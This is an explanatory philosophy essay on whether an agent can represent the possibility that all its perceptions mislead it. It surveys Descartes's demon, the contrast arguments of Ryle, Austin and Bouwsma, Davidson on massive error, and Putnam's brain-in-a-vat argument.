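# Can an agent represent the possibility that all its perceptions mislead it about reality?

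## What the question asks

Perception sometimes misleads, and the perceiver can usually find this out by perceiving more. For example, a traveller on a hot road may see a mirage that looks like water ahead. When she walks closer, she finds only dry road and concludes that there was never any water. Philosophers have long asked whether an error of this kind could extend to everything a person perceives over a whole life, so that no later perception would correct it. The main question here is instead whether an agent in that position, or any agent at all, could even form the thought that it is in that position.

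An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, whether a person, an animal or a program. A *percept* is one item of sensory input, such as the traveller's first glimpse of the shimmering road, and an agent's *percept history* is everything it has perceived up to a given time. Its *world model* is its internal account of what exists and how that produces its percepts. The traveller's world model at first contained water, but after her walk it contained a layer of hot air that bends light from the sky towards her eyes. Both versions explain the glimpse, but only the revised one explains the dry road.

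The mirage is a *local illusion*, a misleading perception that the same agent's other perceptions could expose. It is still local if the traveller turns back before she learns her mistake, because a longer walk would have exposed it. A *global illusion* is a situation in which an agent's whole percept history misleads it about reality, so nothing in that history can expose the error, as the dry road exposed the mirage. An agent can leave a global illusion when it gets new percepts. Someone whom a machine feeds false sensations from birth, and who wakes outside it at forty, was in a global illusion until waking but is not in one afterwards. The hardest case is a global illusion that never ends.

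The global case is different because an agent can check perception only with perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* gives the example of someone who tries to dismiss the idea that a scientist is stimulating her brain, on the grounds that science cannot yet stimulate brains so precisely. But she learned what science can do by looking and listening, and if a scientist is stimulating her brain, this is the sort of thing she would have been misled about. Relying on perception to check a mirage does no harm, because nobody doubts the later perception that the road is dry.

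### Descartes's dream and demon

The classic treatment is René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641, translated by Ian Johnston in 2012). In the first of the six Meditations, Descartes sets out to withhold assent from every opinion he can find any reason to doubt. His senses have sometimes deceived him about things that are tiny or far away, but that seems to give him no reason to doubt many other things, such as that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe with a sheet of paper in his hands. Then he remembers how often he has been convinced of just this while lying undressed in bed. He can find no certain sign that separates waking from sleep, so for all he can tell, he is dreaming now.

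Descartes thinks that some of his beliefs would hold even if he were dreaming. A painter who invents a satyr recombines the limbs of real animals, and even a painter who invented something wholly new would have to use real colours. Similarly, he reasons, even if the hands and heads in dreams are imaginary, dreams must draw on real ingredients, including at least extension, shape, number, place and time. Two and three make five whether he is asleep or awake. A more extreme supposition puts these beliefs in doubt too. An all-powerful God could have made it so that there is no earth, sky, shape or place, while everything appears just as it does now, and could make him go wrong every time he adds two and three. Since God is supposed to be good, Descartes instead imagines a malicious demon of equal power, and resolves to regard the sky, the earth, colours, sounds and his own body as illusions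 the demon has devised to trap him.

A global illusion corrupts the agent's sensory input but leaves its reasoning intact, so the term does not cover the demon's power over arithmetic. The distinction matters because an agent that cannot trust its own inferences also cannot trust its reasoning about the demon.

A tempting route from the mirage to the demon runs as follows: any perception may mislead, therefore all of them may mislead together. As it stands the inference is invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* distinguishes the "universal possibility of delusion" from the "possibility of universal delusion". Write $M(x)$ for "percept $x$ misleads", $\forall x$ for "for every percept $x$" and $\Diamond$ for "it is possible that". The two claims are then

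$$\forall x\,\Diamond M(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Diamond\,\forall x\,M(x),$$

and the left-hand claim does not entail the right-hand one. In a lottery that is certain to have one winning ticket, any ticket you pick may lose, but it is not possible for every ticket to lose.

So the skeptic needs something more, and Descartes supplies it in two ways. One is a premise about where percepts come from. In the Sixth Meditation he recalls an old reason for doubt. He could imagine having any of his waking experiences while asleep. He did not believe that things outside him caused what he seemed to perceive in sleep, and he saw no reason to believe that they caused what he seemed to perceive awake. This doubt concerns the process that produces all his percepts, so it would remain even if he could always tell that he was awake. The encyclopedia calls it the "Always Dreaming Doubt" and distinguishes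 it from the "Now Dreaming Doubt" of the fireside. Commentators disagree about whether Descartes raises it as early as the First Meditation. Newman, a Descartes scholar, argues that he does, and presents this as a challenge to the standard interpretation.

The other way is the demon. Descartes describes a situation in which a single deceptive cause lies behind every percept, and he infers nothing from individual errors. If the description makes sense, universal delusion is possible, and the mirages and dreams served only to prepare the reader for it. The argument therefore depends on whether the description makes sense, and we can also ask whether the person it describes could understand it.

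In the Sixth Meditation, after arguing that God exists and is no deceiver, Descartes offers a test for dreaming. He observes that memory never connects dreams with each other and with the course of life in the way it connects waking events. The test works well for last night's dream because it compares one stretch of the percept history with the rest, as the traveller compared her glimpse with her walk. Nobody can apply it to the whole history, because there is nothing left to compare it with. The Rebus Community's *Skepticism*, a textbook chapter, describes a case the test cannot detect, in which a person's life has been one long, perfectly coherent dream.

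### Representing, believing and ruling out

An agent *represents* a possibility, or entertains it, when it has a thought, or a state in a model, whose content is that possibility. It can do this without believing that the possibility is actual, and without being able to show that it isn't. Comesaña and Klein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* (revised in 2026), illustrate the difference with the proposition that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Anyone who reads that sentence understands it, but hardly anyone believes it, and nobody knows whether it is true. Someone who believed it and was right would only have made a lucky guess.

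Comesaña and Klein also distinguish suspending judgment, which is an attitude towards a proposition, from never having considered the proposition. Two people may both fail to believe that the number of stars is even, one because she has thought about it and sees no way to tell, the other because he has never considered it. The same difference can hold for global illusion. Suppose that every sensation a dog has had since birth came from a computer. The dog would be in a global illusion, but most people would doubt that it could think so. An agent can be deceived without any special concepts, but it may well need some to represent the deception. The interesting question is which concepts it would need.

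Descartes represents the demon without believing in it. He adopts the supposition deliberately and for a limited time, to counteract habit, and he remarks in his synopsis that no one of sound mind ever seriously doubted that there is a world. The encyclopedia's article on his epistemology describes the demon as "perhaps unbelievable, but not unthinkable", and Descartes takes for granted that it is thinkable.

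Most of the later literature does too, and is about ruling such scenarios out. PhilPapers, the main index of philosophy research, introduces Cartesian skepticism as a challenge to explain how we can have knowledge or justified beliefs about the external world if we cannot know that skeptical hypotheses are false. A *skeptical hypothesis* describes a situation in which the agent has the same experience as now but lacks the knowledge it thinks it has. This covers more than global illusion. In one of Comesaña and Klein's cases, a demon gives a bodiless subject the experience of seeing hands while real hands happen to dangle in front of her. Her belief that there are hands there is true, but it isn't knowledge. Bertrand Russell's suggestion that the world might have begun five minutes ago, with false memories and false traces of a past, is also a skeptical hypothesis, though it leaves present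 perception more or less accurate.

Comesaña and Klein state the standard modern argument in two premises. Let $h$ be an ordinary belief, such as that I have hands, and let $SH$ be a skeptical hypothesis on which $h$ is false.

1. If I am justified in believing $h$, then I am justified in believing that $SH$ is false.
2. I am not justified in believing that $SH$ is false.

It follows that I am not justified in believing that I have hands. Some philosophers reject the idea behind the first premise, that justification for a belief carries over to whatever the belief entails. Others hold that we have some justification for denying $SH$, or at least an entitlement to set it aside. Both sides agree that $SH$ is possible. But as Echeverri points out in *Skepticism*, an entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the possibility of a skeptical scenario does not entail that we lack reasons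 for our ordinary beliefs. The skeptic also needs a principle about what having reasons requires.

Both premises of this argument are about a subject who has, or lacks, justification for rejecting $SH$, and it is hard to see what that would mean for a subject who could not understand $SH$. When Comesaña and Klein revise the principle behind the first premise to deal with counterexamples, they restrict it to propositions the subject can grasp. The question of representation therefore comes before the argument about knowledge. If an agent cannot grasp the hypothesis that it is in a global illusion, the argument in this form does not apply to it, though it may be just as deceived. Being able to grasp the hypothesis does not in itself give an agent a reason to believe it or a means of refuting it.

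### The brain in a vat and the lifelong simulation

Modern discussions mostly replace the demon with one of two technological scenarios. One is the brain in a vat. In Hilary Putnam's version, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), quoted in Wright's *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat* (1992), an evil scientist has removed your brain from your body and keeps it alive in a vat of nutrients, while a computer stimulates the nerve endings so that everything seems normal. In Echeverri's version, scientists drug you in your sleep and kidnap you, and from then on a supercomputer produces the neural activity you would have if you were perceiving things around you. When you seem to see a zebra, the computer is producing that activity and no zebra is there.

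In this version of the story, the illusion covers only the kidnapping victim's later perceptions. Her earlier ones, from years among real trees and perhaps real zebras, were accurate. She also learned the words "brain" and "vat" in the usual way, so it is easy to explain how she could come to suspect the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* describes the case that Putnam's argument needs, in which the brains have always been in the vat. Nothing else exists except the vat and a laboratory with the computers, and all of it came about by chance, with no scientist behind it. Such a brain has never had any contact with a tree. Putnam argued from this lack of contact that the thought "I am a brain in a vat" cannot be true of whoever thinks it.

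In the lifelong simulation, all of an agent's percepts come from a computer simulation of a world. The hypothesis can cover one agent or, as in the version in Wikipedia's *Philosophical skepticism*, everyone or even the entire universe. It has two forms, which are easily confused. In one, the agent has a physical brain outside the simulation. The film *The Matrix* (1999), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* cites as a popular treatment, shows this form as a brain-in-a-vat scenario involving many people. The human race lies in giant vats while machines feed it a virtual reality. In the other form, the agent is part of the computation, along with its body, its brain and its neighbours, and nothing of it exists outside the simulation except the hardware that runs it.

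This difference affects what the agent would have to represent. *Base-level reality* is the reality that is not itself simulated inside another one. For a brain in a vat, base-level reality contains brains and vats, and the brain's experience at least includes images of such things. For a fully simulated agent, base-level reality might have different laws of physics and contain nothing like the brains or computers the agent knows. The agent could hardly picture that reality. At best, it could have a very general thought, such as "what I perceive depends on a process that I do not perceive at all". Whether this scenario counts as an illusion is also disputed, since David Chalmers holds that the objects around us would be perfectly real even in a simulation.

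### What could count as evidence

Three bodies of work bear on whether an agent can represent a global illusion. In the first, philosophers of language and mind ask what gives a thought its content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism*, a skeptical hypothesis can undermine my belief that there is a tree outside only if the belief would have the same content whether or not the hypothesis were true. *Content externalism*, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, casts doubt on whether the content would be the same. If I were a brain in a vat, the thought I would express with "tree" might not be about trees. And if surroundings can change the content of a thought about trees, they may also change the content of the thought "all my perceptions mislead me". Such an argument could show that certain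 agents cannot have certain thoughts, however clever they are, but it would not by itself give a probability to any scenario.

Logicians, probability theorists and machine learning researchers work with models of agents. In these models, they can ask precisely whether some component, such as a state, a variable or a weighted hypothesis, corresponds to a global illusion. One working model with such a component would show that agents of that design can have one. A proof that no such component can exist would apply to all and only the agents that meet its assumptions. The weakness of this approach is that the model's builder labels a state "everything is simulated", which leaves open the philosophers' question of whether the state means that to the agent.

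Experiments can test agents that actually exist. Psychologists can study how people tell what they saw from what they imagined, and computer scientists can run comparable tests on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue it. These experiments can show which abilities an agent has and what cues those abilities depend on. They are much better suited to local illusions than to global ones, because the experimenter has to know which items were real in order to score the answers, and nobody can score a person's answer to whether her whole life is a simulation. An experimenter who controls every input to a program does know what is real, but the program's answers are hard to interpret. If a language model produces the sentence "perhaps everything I perceive is simulated", that is only weak evidence that it represents the possibility, since people have written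 many such sentences and a model trained on their text could reproduce one without representing the possibility.

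## Whether error needs a background of true perception

Descartes assumed that we can conceive of a deceiving demon. Several twentieth-century philosophers denied this, holding that a word like "illusion" gets its meaning from a contrast with correct perception, so someone who calls every perception an illusion removes the contrast and no longer means anything definite. *The Return of the Evil Genius*, an essay on attempts to refute skepticism, groups O. K. Bouwsma with George Berkeley and Putnam as philosophers who argue that the doubt itself is incoherent. If such an argument succeeds, no agent can represent a global illusion, because there is nothing coherent to represent.

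### Coins, ice and ducks

Gilbert Ryle gives the best-known version in *Dilemmas* (1954), where he responds to the argument that because the senses sometimes deceive us, they may always deceive us. He replies that counterfeiters in a country without coinage would have nothing to copy. Where there is a coinage, a citizen who cannot tell good coins from bad may suspect any coin she receives. But Ryle thinks she cannot entertain the proposition that possibly all coins are counterfeit, because there would be no answer to the question "Counterfeits of what?" He adds that ice could not be thin if ice could not be thick. Similarly, a judge who has heard many liars may expect today's witness to be another, but to wonder whether the witness is lying, he has to consider what an honest answer would be.

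Ryle also argues from how we discover mistakes. When a proof-reader misses a misprint, someone else finds it by looking at the page. A proof-reader who admits that he may have missed one isn't admitting that he may always miss all of them. We know about failures of eyesight because somebody's eyesight exposed them, so a list of them is poor evidence that eyesight never works. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from many individual illusions to the conclusion that all perception is illusory. It doesn't answer Descartes's demon hypothesis, which isn't inferred from past mistakes, so Ryle has only his argument about counterfeit coins to use against it.

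In his lectures *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962), J. L. Austin examines how people use words such as "real" and "deceived". To call something a real duck is to rule out some particular way of not being one, such as being a decoy or a toy. Someone who asks "Is it real?" without saying a real what, or real as opposed to what, has not asked a definite question. Austin also held that talk of deception makes sense only where people are mostly not deceived and can check the odd case against normal ones.

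The skeptic can meet the first of these demands. In the brain-in-a-vat story, what seems to be a tree is only a pattern of stimulation from a computer. That account of how something can fail to be a tree is no vaguer than "decoy". The skeptic cannot meet the demand for a check, because the brain has no procedure for distinguishing a real tree from the stimulation. Whether that matters depends on whether an agent can understand a difference it cannot detect.

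### Tom's flowers

People have made the same kind of objection about dreams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on content externalism cites Bouwsma, along with Tyler Burge, for the idea that one must already have had waking thoughts to interpret something as a dream. It presents the demon as the skeptic's way to avoid such worries. But Bouwsma's "Descartes' Evil Genius" (1949) uses a story to try to show that the demon doesn't avoid them. *Bouwsma* (2019), a blog post, reproduces the main passages.

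In Bouwsma's story, the demon, whom he calls the evil genius, first replaces everything around a young man named Tom with paper. Tom finds out, because he knows the difference between paper and flowers. The genius then leaves nothing there at all, but arranges for Tom to see, smell and touch just as before, so that Tom still believes the flowers and his girlfriend Milly are there. Tom has no idea anything is wrong, so nobody notices the genius's success. The genius therefore starts whispering doubts, and eventually tells Tom that the flowers are an illusion.

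Tom doesn't understand what this means. The genius holds the flowers up to a mirror and explains that the reflection, which Tom can see but not smell or touch, is a "thin" illusion, while the flowers in front of the mirror are a "thick" one. The genius has an extra sense, for which Bouwsma invents the verb "cerpicio", and when he uses it on the flowers he finds nothing there. Tom answers that the genius then doesn't mean by "illusion" or "flowers" what everybody else means. He says that what people mean by flowers is still on the table, and that a deceiver ought to learn the language of the people he wants to deceive.

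Bouwsma's story poses a dilemma for the genius. Tom can expose a fake that differs from the real thing in some way he can detect, as paper does. Otherwise, he has no reason to call it a fake. The second half of the dilemma holds only if Tom's words are about nothing beyond what he can detect, and the story gives two reasons to doubt that.

One objection to Bouwsma is that Tom understands more than he admits. He remarks that what the genius destroyed is whatever the genius used to cerpicio, which correctly describes the loss even though Tom lacks that sense. A person blind from birth can likewise understand that other people detect something she does not. Tom may refuse to call his situation an "illusion", but he can think that an observer with a further sense would find nothing on the table, which is close to the thought Bouwsma wants to deny him.

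The other is that Tom had a normal life before the paper. He learned the word "flower" from flowers that the genius could cerpicio, and if he means things of that kind, he is wrong that they are still there. His reply would be stronger from someone who had lived in the illusion from birth. It would then resemble Chalmers's view, in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, that most of our beliefs would be true in a perfect simulation. Even that might not rule out a deceiver, since *Illusory world skepticism* (2024) argues that deception remains possible even if simulated things are real.

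The blog post tentatively suggests that if we already know the difference between illusion and reality, we also know that the external world is not an illusion. But we can know the difference between two cases without knowing which one we are in, just as we know the difference between even and odd numbers without knowing whether the number of stars is even or odd.

### The contrast argument, step by step

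Neither Ryle nor Bouwsma nor Austin sets the argument out in premises. Aimed at the question of representation, a version that keeps what they have in common would be:

1. An agent understands "illusion" only if it understands what it would be for a perception not to be an illusion.
2. An agent understands that only if some of its own perceptions are not illusions.
3. In a global illusion, all of the agent's perceptions are illusions.
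4. So an agent in a global illusion does not understand "illusion" and cannot think that it is in one.

If the argument is sound, any agent that thinks "all my perceptions are illusions" is wrong. This doesn't show that global illusions are impossible, since an agent could be in one without understanding it, like the dog fed by a computer.

The first premise is hard to fault. We understand some words, such as "identical to itself", although nobody can describe a thing they fail to apply to. But a mirage of water is a mirage because there is no water, so anyone who understands that it is a mirage has some idea of what it would be for water to be there.

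The second premise moves from a contrast the agent can think of to a contrast that exists, and Ryle's own examples do not support this step. For some ice to be thin, thick ice must be possible, but it need not exist. In a mild winter all the ice in a country may be thin, and skaters can still recognise that it is. We understand "mortal" by contrast with "immortal" without having met any immortals. Ryle's coin example does not support the step either. Suppose a treasury announces the design of a new coin, and forgers circulate copies before the mint has struck any. Every such coin in circulation is then a counterfeit of the coin the treasury authorised, even though no genuine one exists yet.

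Counterfeiting does require an authority and a design, which is why nobody can counterfeit in a country that has never had money. But a misleading perception seems to need less. It has to make things look a way they aren't, and it isn't obvious why this should require some other perception to be accurate. So the main reply to the contrast argument is that a concept may require us to conceive of a contrasting case without requiring that any such case exist.

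An agent could also learn what error is from something other than perception. Ryle points out that people sometimes multiply 8 by 7 and get 54, and that they catch such slips by recalculating more carefully. A global illusion leaves reasoning intact, so a lifelong victim could do the same. She could learn from arithmetic that there was a right answer even while she was sure of a wrong one. She would still have to apply this idea to her surroundings, but the second premise gives no reason why she couldn't.

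The argument does succeed against an agent with a poorer concept of illusion. Suppose a traveller uses "illusion" to mean only a perception that clashes with other perceptions and is rejected in their favour. She could acquire this concept inside a lifelong simulation, where she might seem to see water on a road and then find the road dry. But she could not use it to think that all her perceptions are illusions, because each illusion, in her sense, requires some perceptions that are not. Austin's demand for a check against normal cases amounts to much the same requirement. To represent a global illusion, an agent needs an idea of how things are that does not reduce to what its further perceptions would show.

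The reply is also open to objection, because it assumes that an agent that may never have met any water can still think about the good case, in which water really is there. Some philosophers deny this, most famously Putnam, who held that a word cannot refer to a kind of thing with which its user has no causal connection at all. If they are right, even drawing the contrast in thought requires some actual connection with water. The contrast argument would then hold, but it would depend on a theory of what gives thoughts their content, which Ryle and Austin do not supply.

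### Davidson on massive error

In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), Donald Davidson argues that most of any thinker's beliefs must be true. He considers an interpreter who has to work out an unknown language without a dictionary. She can observe only which sentences a speaker accepts and what is happening at the time. Suppose the speaker accepts a certain sentence whenever it starts to rain. The natural guess is that the sentence means "it is raining", but the evidence also fits the guess that it means "it is snowing" and the speaker is always wrong about the weather. If the interpreter took guesses like the second one seriously, she could never find out what he means or believes, so she has to assume that he is mostly right about the things he is responding to.

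So far this is only advice to interpreters, but Davidson thinks there are no facts about what a speaker means and believes beyond what a fully informed interpreter could learn in this way. In the simplest cases, then, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. If rain regularly causes a belief, the belief is about rain and is usually true. The speaker can still make many mistakes, but only among a larger number of true beliefs.

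The interpreter might share the speaker's errors. If both live in the same simulation, they may agree only because they make the same mistakes. Davidson answers by imagining an omniscient interpreter, who knows everything about the world and about what would cause the speaker to accept any sentence. She uses the ordinary method, so she finds the speaker mostly right by her own standards, and since her standards are correct, the speaker is mostly right.

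Suppose a brain has always been in a vat, and it accepts "there is a tree" when the computer goes into a certain state. On this view, an omniscient interpreter would take the sentence to be about that state, and it would be true. The brain would be ignorant of a great deal, but it would not be massively mistaken.

The omniscient interpreter proves less than she seems to. Let $O$ be the claim that such an interpreter exists and is interpreting the speaker, and let $T$ be the claim that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. Write $\Box$ for "necessarily". Davidson's story supports

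$$\Box(O \to T) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Diamond O,$$

and from these it follows that $\Diamond T$, but not that $T$. The speaker's beliefs *could* be mostly true, which no skeptic denies. Davidson can answer that the speaker believes the same things whether or not anybody is interpreting him, so whatever she would find is already there. But this relies on her method giving the right answer about what he believes, which is what a skeptic will question. The interpreter makes the theory vivid without adding any support to it, and everything depends on the claim that basic beliefs are about their regular causes.

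That claim depends on some way of picking out *the* cause. When the brain in the vat accepts "there is a tree", the causes include the state of the computer, the current in the wires and the firing of the brain's own nerve endings. When an ordinary person accepts it, the causes include the tree, the light it reflects and the activity of the retina. An interpreter chooses the tree because trees are what she notices and talks about. It is much less clear which cause she should choose for the brain, or whether any choice would be correct.

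Davidson's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it is about beliefs and not perceptions. He can accept that the woman who grew up among real trees before scientists put her brain in a vat may now be wrong about everything she seems to see, since an interpreter who knew her history would not take her word "tree" to be about computer states. She still has many true beliefs about what trees are like and where she grew up. For the same reason, his conclusion leaves room for an agent who distrusts its perceptions, bases few beliefs on them and is right to do so.

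Davidson argues that massive error cannot happen, but an agent may still be able to think of something that cannot happen. For example, mathematicians understood the claim that there is a largest prime number well enough to refute it. If Davidson is right, the thought "most of my beliefs are false" can never be true of anybody, but people might still have it.

### Thinking about what one misperceives

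Davidson ties what a belief is about very closely to the belief's being true, but there is reason to think the tie is looser for perception. Philosophers have long accepted that somebody can see an object, get nearly everything about it wrong and still think about it. Alford-Duguid, in *Thinking through illusion* (2020), argues that the same holds for properties such as shapes and colours. For example, a man sees a round vase from an odd angle, so that it looks oval, and reasonably believes that it is oval. According to Alford-Duguid, he can still think about the vase's actual shape, as "that shape", from the same misleading experience.

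The evidence is how the man revises his beliefs. He watches the vase roll and concludes that things of that shape can roll. When he gets a better view, he sees that the vase is round. He still believes that things of that shape can roll but no longer believes that the shape is oval, and he might say that he had mistaken that shape for an oval. This makes sense if "that shape" referred to roundness all along. An opponent can insist that the man never saw the roundness. Alford-Duguid admits that the article has no decisive reply to this and hopes to persuade only readers who are mildly skeptical.

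A perceptual link keeps the man's thought on the shape. Alford-Duguid borrows an account of such links from Macpherson and Batty (2016), who describe someone to whom every colour looks slightly lighter and more saturated than it is. A dark blue car looks light blue to her. But her experience would change if the car's colour changed, and she can tell which of two cars is darker. Macpherson and Batty conclude that she perceives the colours, though never accurately.

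Suppose that her colour vision has been like this since birth, so that no colour has ever looked to her the way it is. If Alford-Duguid is right, she can still think about the car's colour and wonder whether it is as it looks, and from there reach the true thought that colours are *never* as they look to her. The second premise of the contrast argument would then be false, at least for colours. Davidson's interpreter might object that a woman who has only ever applied "light blue" to dark blue things means dark blue by it, and so is not mistaken. Even setting that objection aside, some of her beliefs about colours are true, because she gets the comparisons right. The link requires this, since on Macpherson and Batty's account she has to be in a position to know something about the colours she misperceives.

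Many philosophers think that an illusory experience works like false testimony. When a man sees a round vase as oval, his experience falsely conveys that the vase is oval. Ryle had already complained about people who treat their eyes and ears as foreign correspondents sending home fabricated messages. On this view, a woman who sees an oval vase as oval could have an experience with the same content, which would explain why they both reasonably believe that the vase they see is oval. Alford-Duguid objects that the man's experience also puts him in touch with roundness, and its content has to reflect that somehow. If the content requires the vase to be round, the woman's experience is inaccurate too, although she sees the shape correctly. Alford-Duguid also rejects subtler versions of the view, and concludes that experience can fall short in two separate ways, by misleading a person about a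 property or by failing to put her in touch with it at all.

A global illusion could be of either sort. If an agent's perceptions all distort things that it really perceives, as with the skewed colours, it can think about those things and suspect that they differ from how they look. The lifelong brain in a vat is much worse off. Its experience depends on the computer's states, so it may seem to have a perceptual link with them. But Alford-Duguid limits how wrong a perceiver can be about a property and still think about it. She must get the general kind of property right, so she can think about a round thing's shape if she takes it for an oval, but not if she takes it for a triangle. Nor can anyone think about mass or electric charge just by looking. A brain that takes charges in a circuit for the shape of a vase is well past both limits.

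The account also doesn't help Tom, who has nothing in front of him. Alford-Duguid leaves hallucinations aside, on the grounds that common sense is unclear about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one form of content externalism on which a person who says "that flower" when no flower is there may only have the illusion of having a thought about a particular thing.

The brain could describe the cause of its experiences instead of pointing to it. Alford-Duguid mentions Chalmers's earlier suggestion that an experience of a red apple presents its colour "as the normal cause of experiences of this sort". Alford-Duguid doubts that anything so complicated is part of what we see, but an agent could still arrive at such a description by reflection. A brain could think "the normal cause of experiences like this one is nothing like what it seems to be" without having perceived that cause correctly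 or knowing what kind of thing it is, though it would need to be able to mean *cause* by "cause".

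## Whether a lifelong brain in a vat could think that it is one

Putnam's chapter *Brains in a vat* (1981, online 2012) opens with an ant crawling across sand and leaving a track that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and did not mean to depict anybody. If a cartoonist had traced the same line on purpose, it would be a picture of him. So the shape of the line does not determine whom it depicts, or whether it depicts anyone.

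Putnam holds that mental images, and the words that run through our heads, are no more about things by their own nature than the ant's track is. This is harder to accept than the same claim about lines in sand, since we naturally suppose that the cartoonist's line depicts Churchill because she was thinking of him, and that her thought needed no such help to be about him. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, sets out the examples Putnam relies on. On a planet where there have never been trees, somebody finds a sheet of paper on which spilled paint has made what we would take for a picture of a tree. She may now have a mental image exactly like yours when you imagine a tree, but according to Putnam hers is not an image of a tree. In another example, you memorise a speech in Japanese from the radio and go through it silently, while hypnosis gives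 you the feeling that you understand it. You still aren't thinking about whatever the speech was about.

Putnam also imagines a computer that converses by typed messages so well that nobody can tell it from a person. It has no sense organs and no body, and its program makes no provision for either. It can discuss the scenery of New England but could not recognise an apple tree in front of it. If every apple vanished, it would go on discussing apples just as before. Putnam concludes that its words do not refer to anything.

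He concludes from such cases that nobody can refer to trees without some causal connection with them, or with things in terms of which one can describe them. Philosophers call this the *causal constraint*. Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited* (2022), point out that this constraint is modest. The connection can be very indirect. A child who has never seen a volcano can refer to volcanoes because she learned the word from a community in which somebody had seen one. She can also refer to winged horses, which nobody has ever encountered, because she can describe them in terms of wings and horses. And the constraint is only a necessary condition for reference, so one can accept it without having a theory of what each word refers to.

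### Twin Earth

Putnam's best-known argument that surroundings influence meaning comes from an earlier paper, published in 1975. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Oscar lives on Earth and knows no chemistry. Another planet, Twin Earth, is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a quite different molecular structure, which Putnam labels XYZ. The liquid looks like water and behaves like it in everyday conditions. Oscar has a double on Twin Earth, Toscar, who is internally identical to him.

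Oscar and Toscar each point at a glass and say "That is water." Putnam judges that Oscar's remark is true only if the glass contains water, and Toscar's only if it contains XYZ. So Toscar would be wrong if he called a glass of water from Earth "water", although he could not tell. Putnam thinks the same was true in 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the two liquids apart.

That claim is about words, but it is hard to accept it without accepting a similar claim about beliefs. If a tree surgeon tells me that there are elms in Bloomington and I take his words at face value, I also take him to *believe* that there are elms in Bloomington. Burge argued in 1979 that the beliefs we attribute to people depend on how we understand their words. If so, Oscar and Toscar have different beliefs as well as different vocabularies.

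Write $N(x)$ for everything about a thinker's brain and body that we can describe without mentioning meanings or surroundings, and $C(x)$ for the contents of the thinker's thoughts. Content internalists hold that for any two thinkers,

$$N(x) = N(y) \;\to\; C(x) = C(y).$$

Content externalists deny that two thinkers in the same internal state must have the same thoughts, and they use Oscar and Toscar as a counterexample. An ordinary person and a brain in a vat with exactly the same nerve firings could be another counterexample.

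### Putnam's argument

In Putnam's scenario, every sentient being is a lifelong brain in a vat. The machinery gives them a shared hallucination, so when one seems to speak, another seems to hear it. From here on, *BIV* means a brain in this situation.

Putnam leaves out the evil scientist so that the brain has nobody outside the vat to borrow words from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if there were a scientist, the brain could presumably borrow words from him, much as the child borrows "volcano". Its word "tree" might then refer to real trees.

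By the causal constraint, a BIV's words "brain" and "vat" do not refer to brains and vats, even though it is a brain in a vat. Its brain helps produce every word it uses, "teapot" as much as "brain", so this causal link does not connect the word "brain" in particular with brains. Likewise, nothing connects its word "vat" in particular with vats, the way seeing vats does for us.

What they do refer to is less clear. The BIV's language, which philosophers call *vat-English*, matches English word for word in how it seems to its speaker. Putnam offers three candidates for what "tree" could refer to in it:

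- trees "in the image", meaning the tree-like things in the BIV's experience
- the electronic impulses that cause its experiences of trees
- the features of the computer program that are responsible for those impulses.

He does not choose between them, and he allows that the word might refer to nothing.

If a BIV produces the sentence "We are brains in a vat," the sentence is false on both readings. On the reading that uses the image, it is true only if the BIVs are brains in a vat in the image, meaning that they appear that way to themselves. But in the story they seem to themselves to have bodies and walk among trees. On the reading that uses the program, the sentence is true only if they are certain pieces of software, but they are lumps of tissue.

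The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the result is less certain if the sentence's truth depends on electronic states. Suppose the sentence is true whenever the machinery is in a certain state $Q$. Nothing yet prevents the machinery from being in $Q$, so the sentence could be true. Putnam could reply that $Q$ should be the state that would give the BIVs the experience of being brains in a vat, and the machinery never gives them that experience. This seems reasonable, but it shows that the verdict depends on details that the causal constraint does not supply. If the BIVs' words refer to nothing, the sentence has no definite meaning and so fails to be true for a different reason.

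Either way, the sentence is not true when a BIV produces it. When one of us produces it, it has its English meaning and is false, because we are not BIVs. Putnam compares it to "I do not exist", which is false whenever anybody thinks it. As Ludwig explains, this does not make BIVs impossible. We could have been BIVs, but then the sentence would have meant something else in our language.

If Putnam is right, we can describe a BIV's situation in detail, including the nutrient fluid, but the BIV cannot describe it in those terms. More intelligence or more percepts of the kind it has always had would not help, because its words lack a connection to the things they would have to be about. Wright thinks the same is presumably true of Descartes's demon, since a demon who had always faked the material world would also have prevented everyone's words from referring to it. If so, Descartes could not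 have thought about such a demon had one existed.

### From a false sentence to a fact about me

Putnam wanted to show that we are *not* BIVs, which requires more than facts about what a BIV's sentences mean. Anthony Brueckner's 1986 reconstruction, which he later refined, makes the extra step explicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a version that uses the program reading. Let "brain\*" stand for whatever feature of the program gives a BIV its experiences of brains, and "vat\*" for the feature that gives it experiences of vats. All quoted sentences below have the meanings they have when I use them.

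1. Either I am a BIV and speak vat-English, or I am not a BIV and speak English.
2. If I am a BIV, "I am a BIV" is true if and only if I am a brain\* in a vat\*.
3. If I am a BIV, I am not a brain\* in a vat\*.
4. So if I am a BIV, "I am a BIV" is not true (from 2 and 3).
5. If I am not a BIV, "I am a BIV" is true if and only if I am a BIV.
6. So if I am not a BIV, "I am a BIV" is not true (from 5).
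7. So "I am a BIV" is not true (from 1, 4 and 6).
8. "I am a BIV" is not true if and only if "I am not a BIV" is true.
9. So "I am not a BIV" is true (from 7 and 8).

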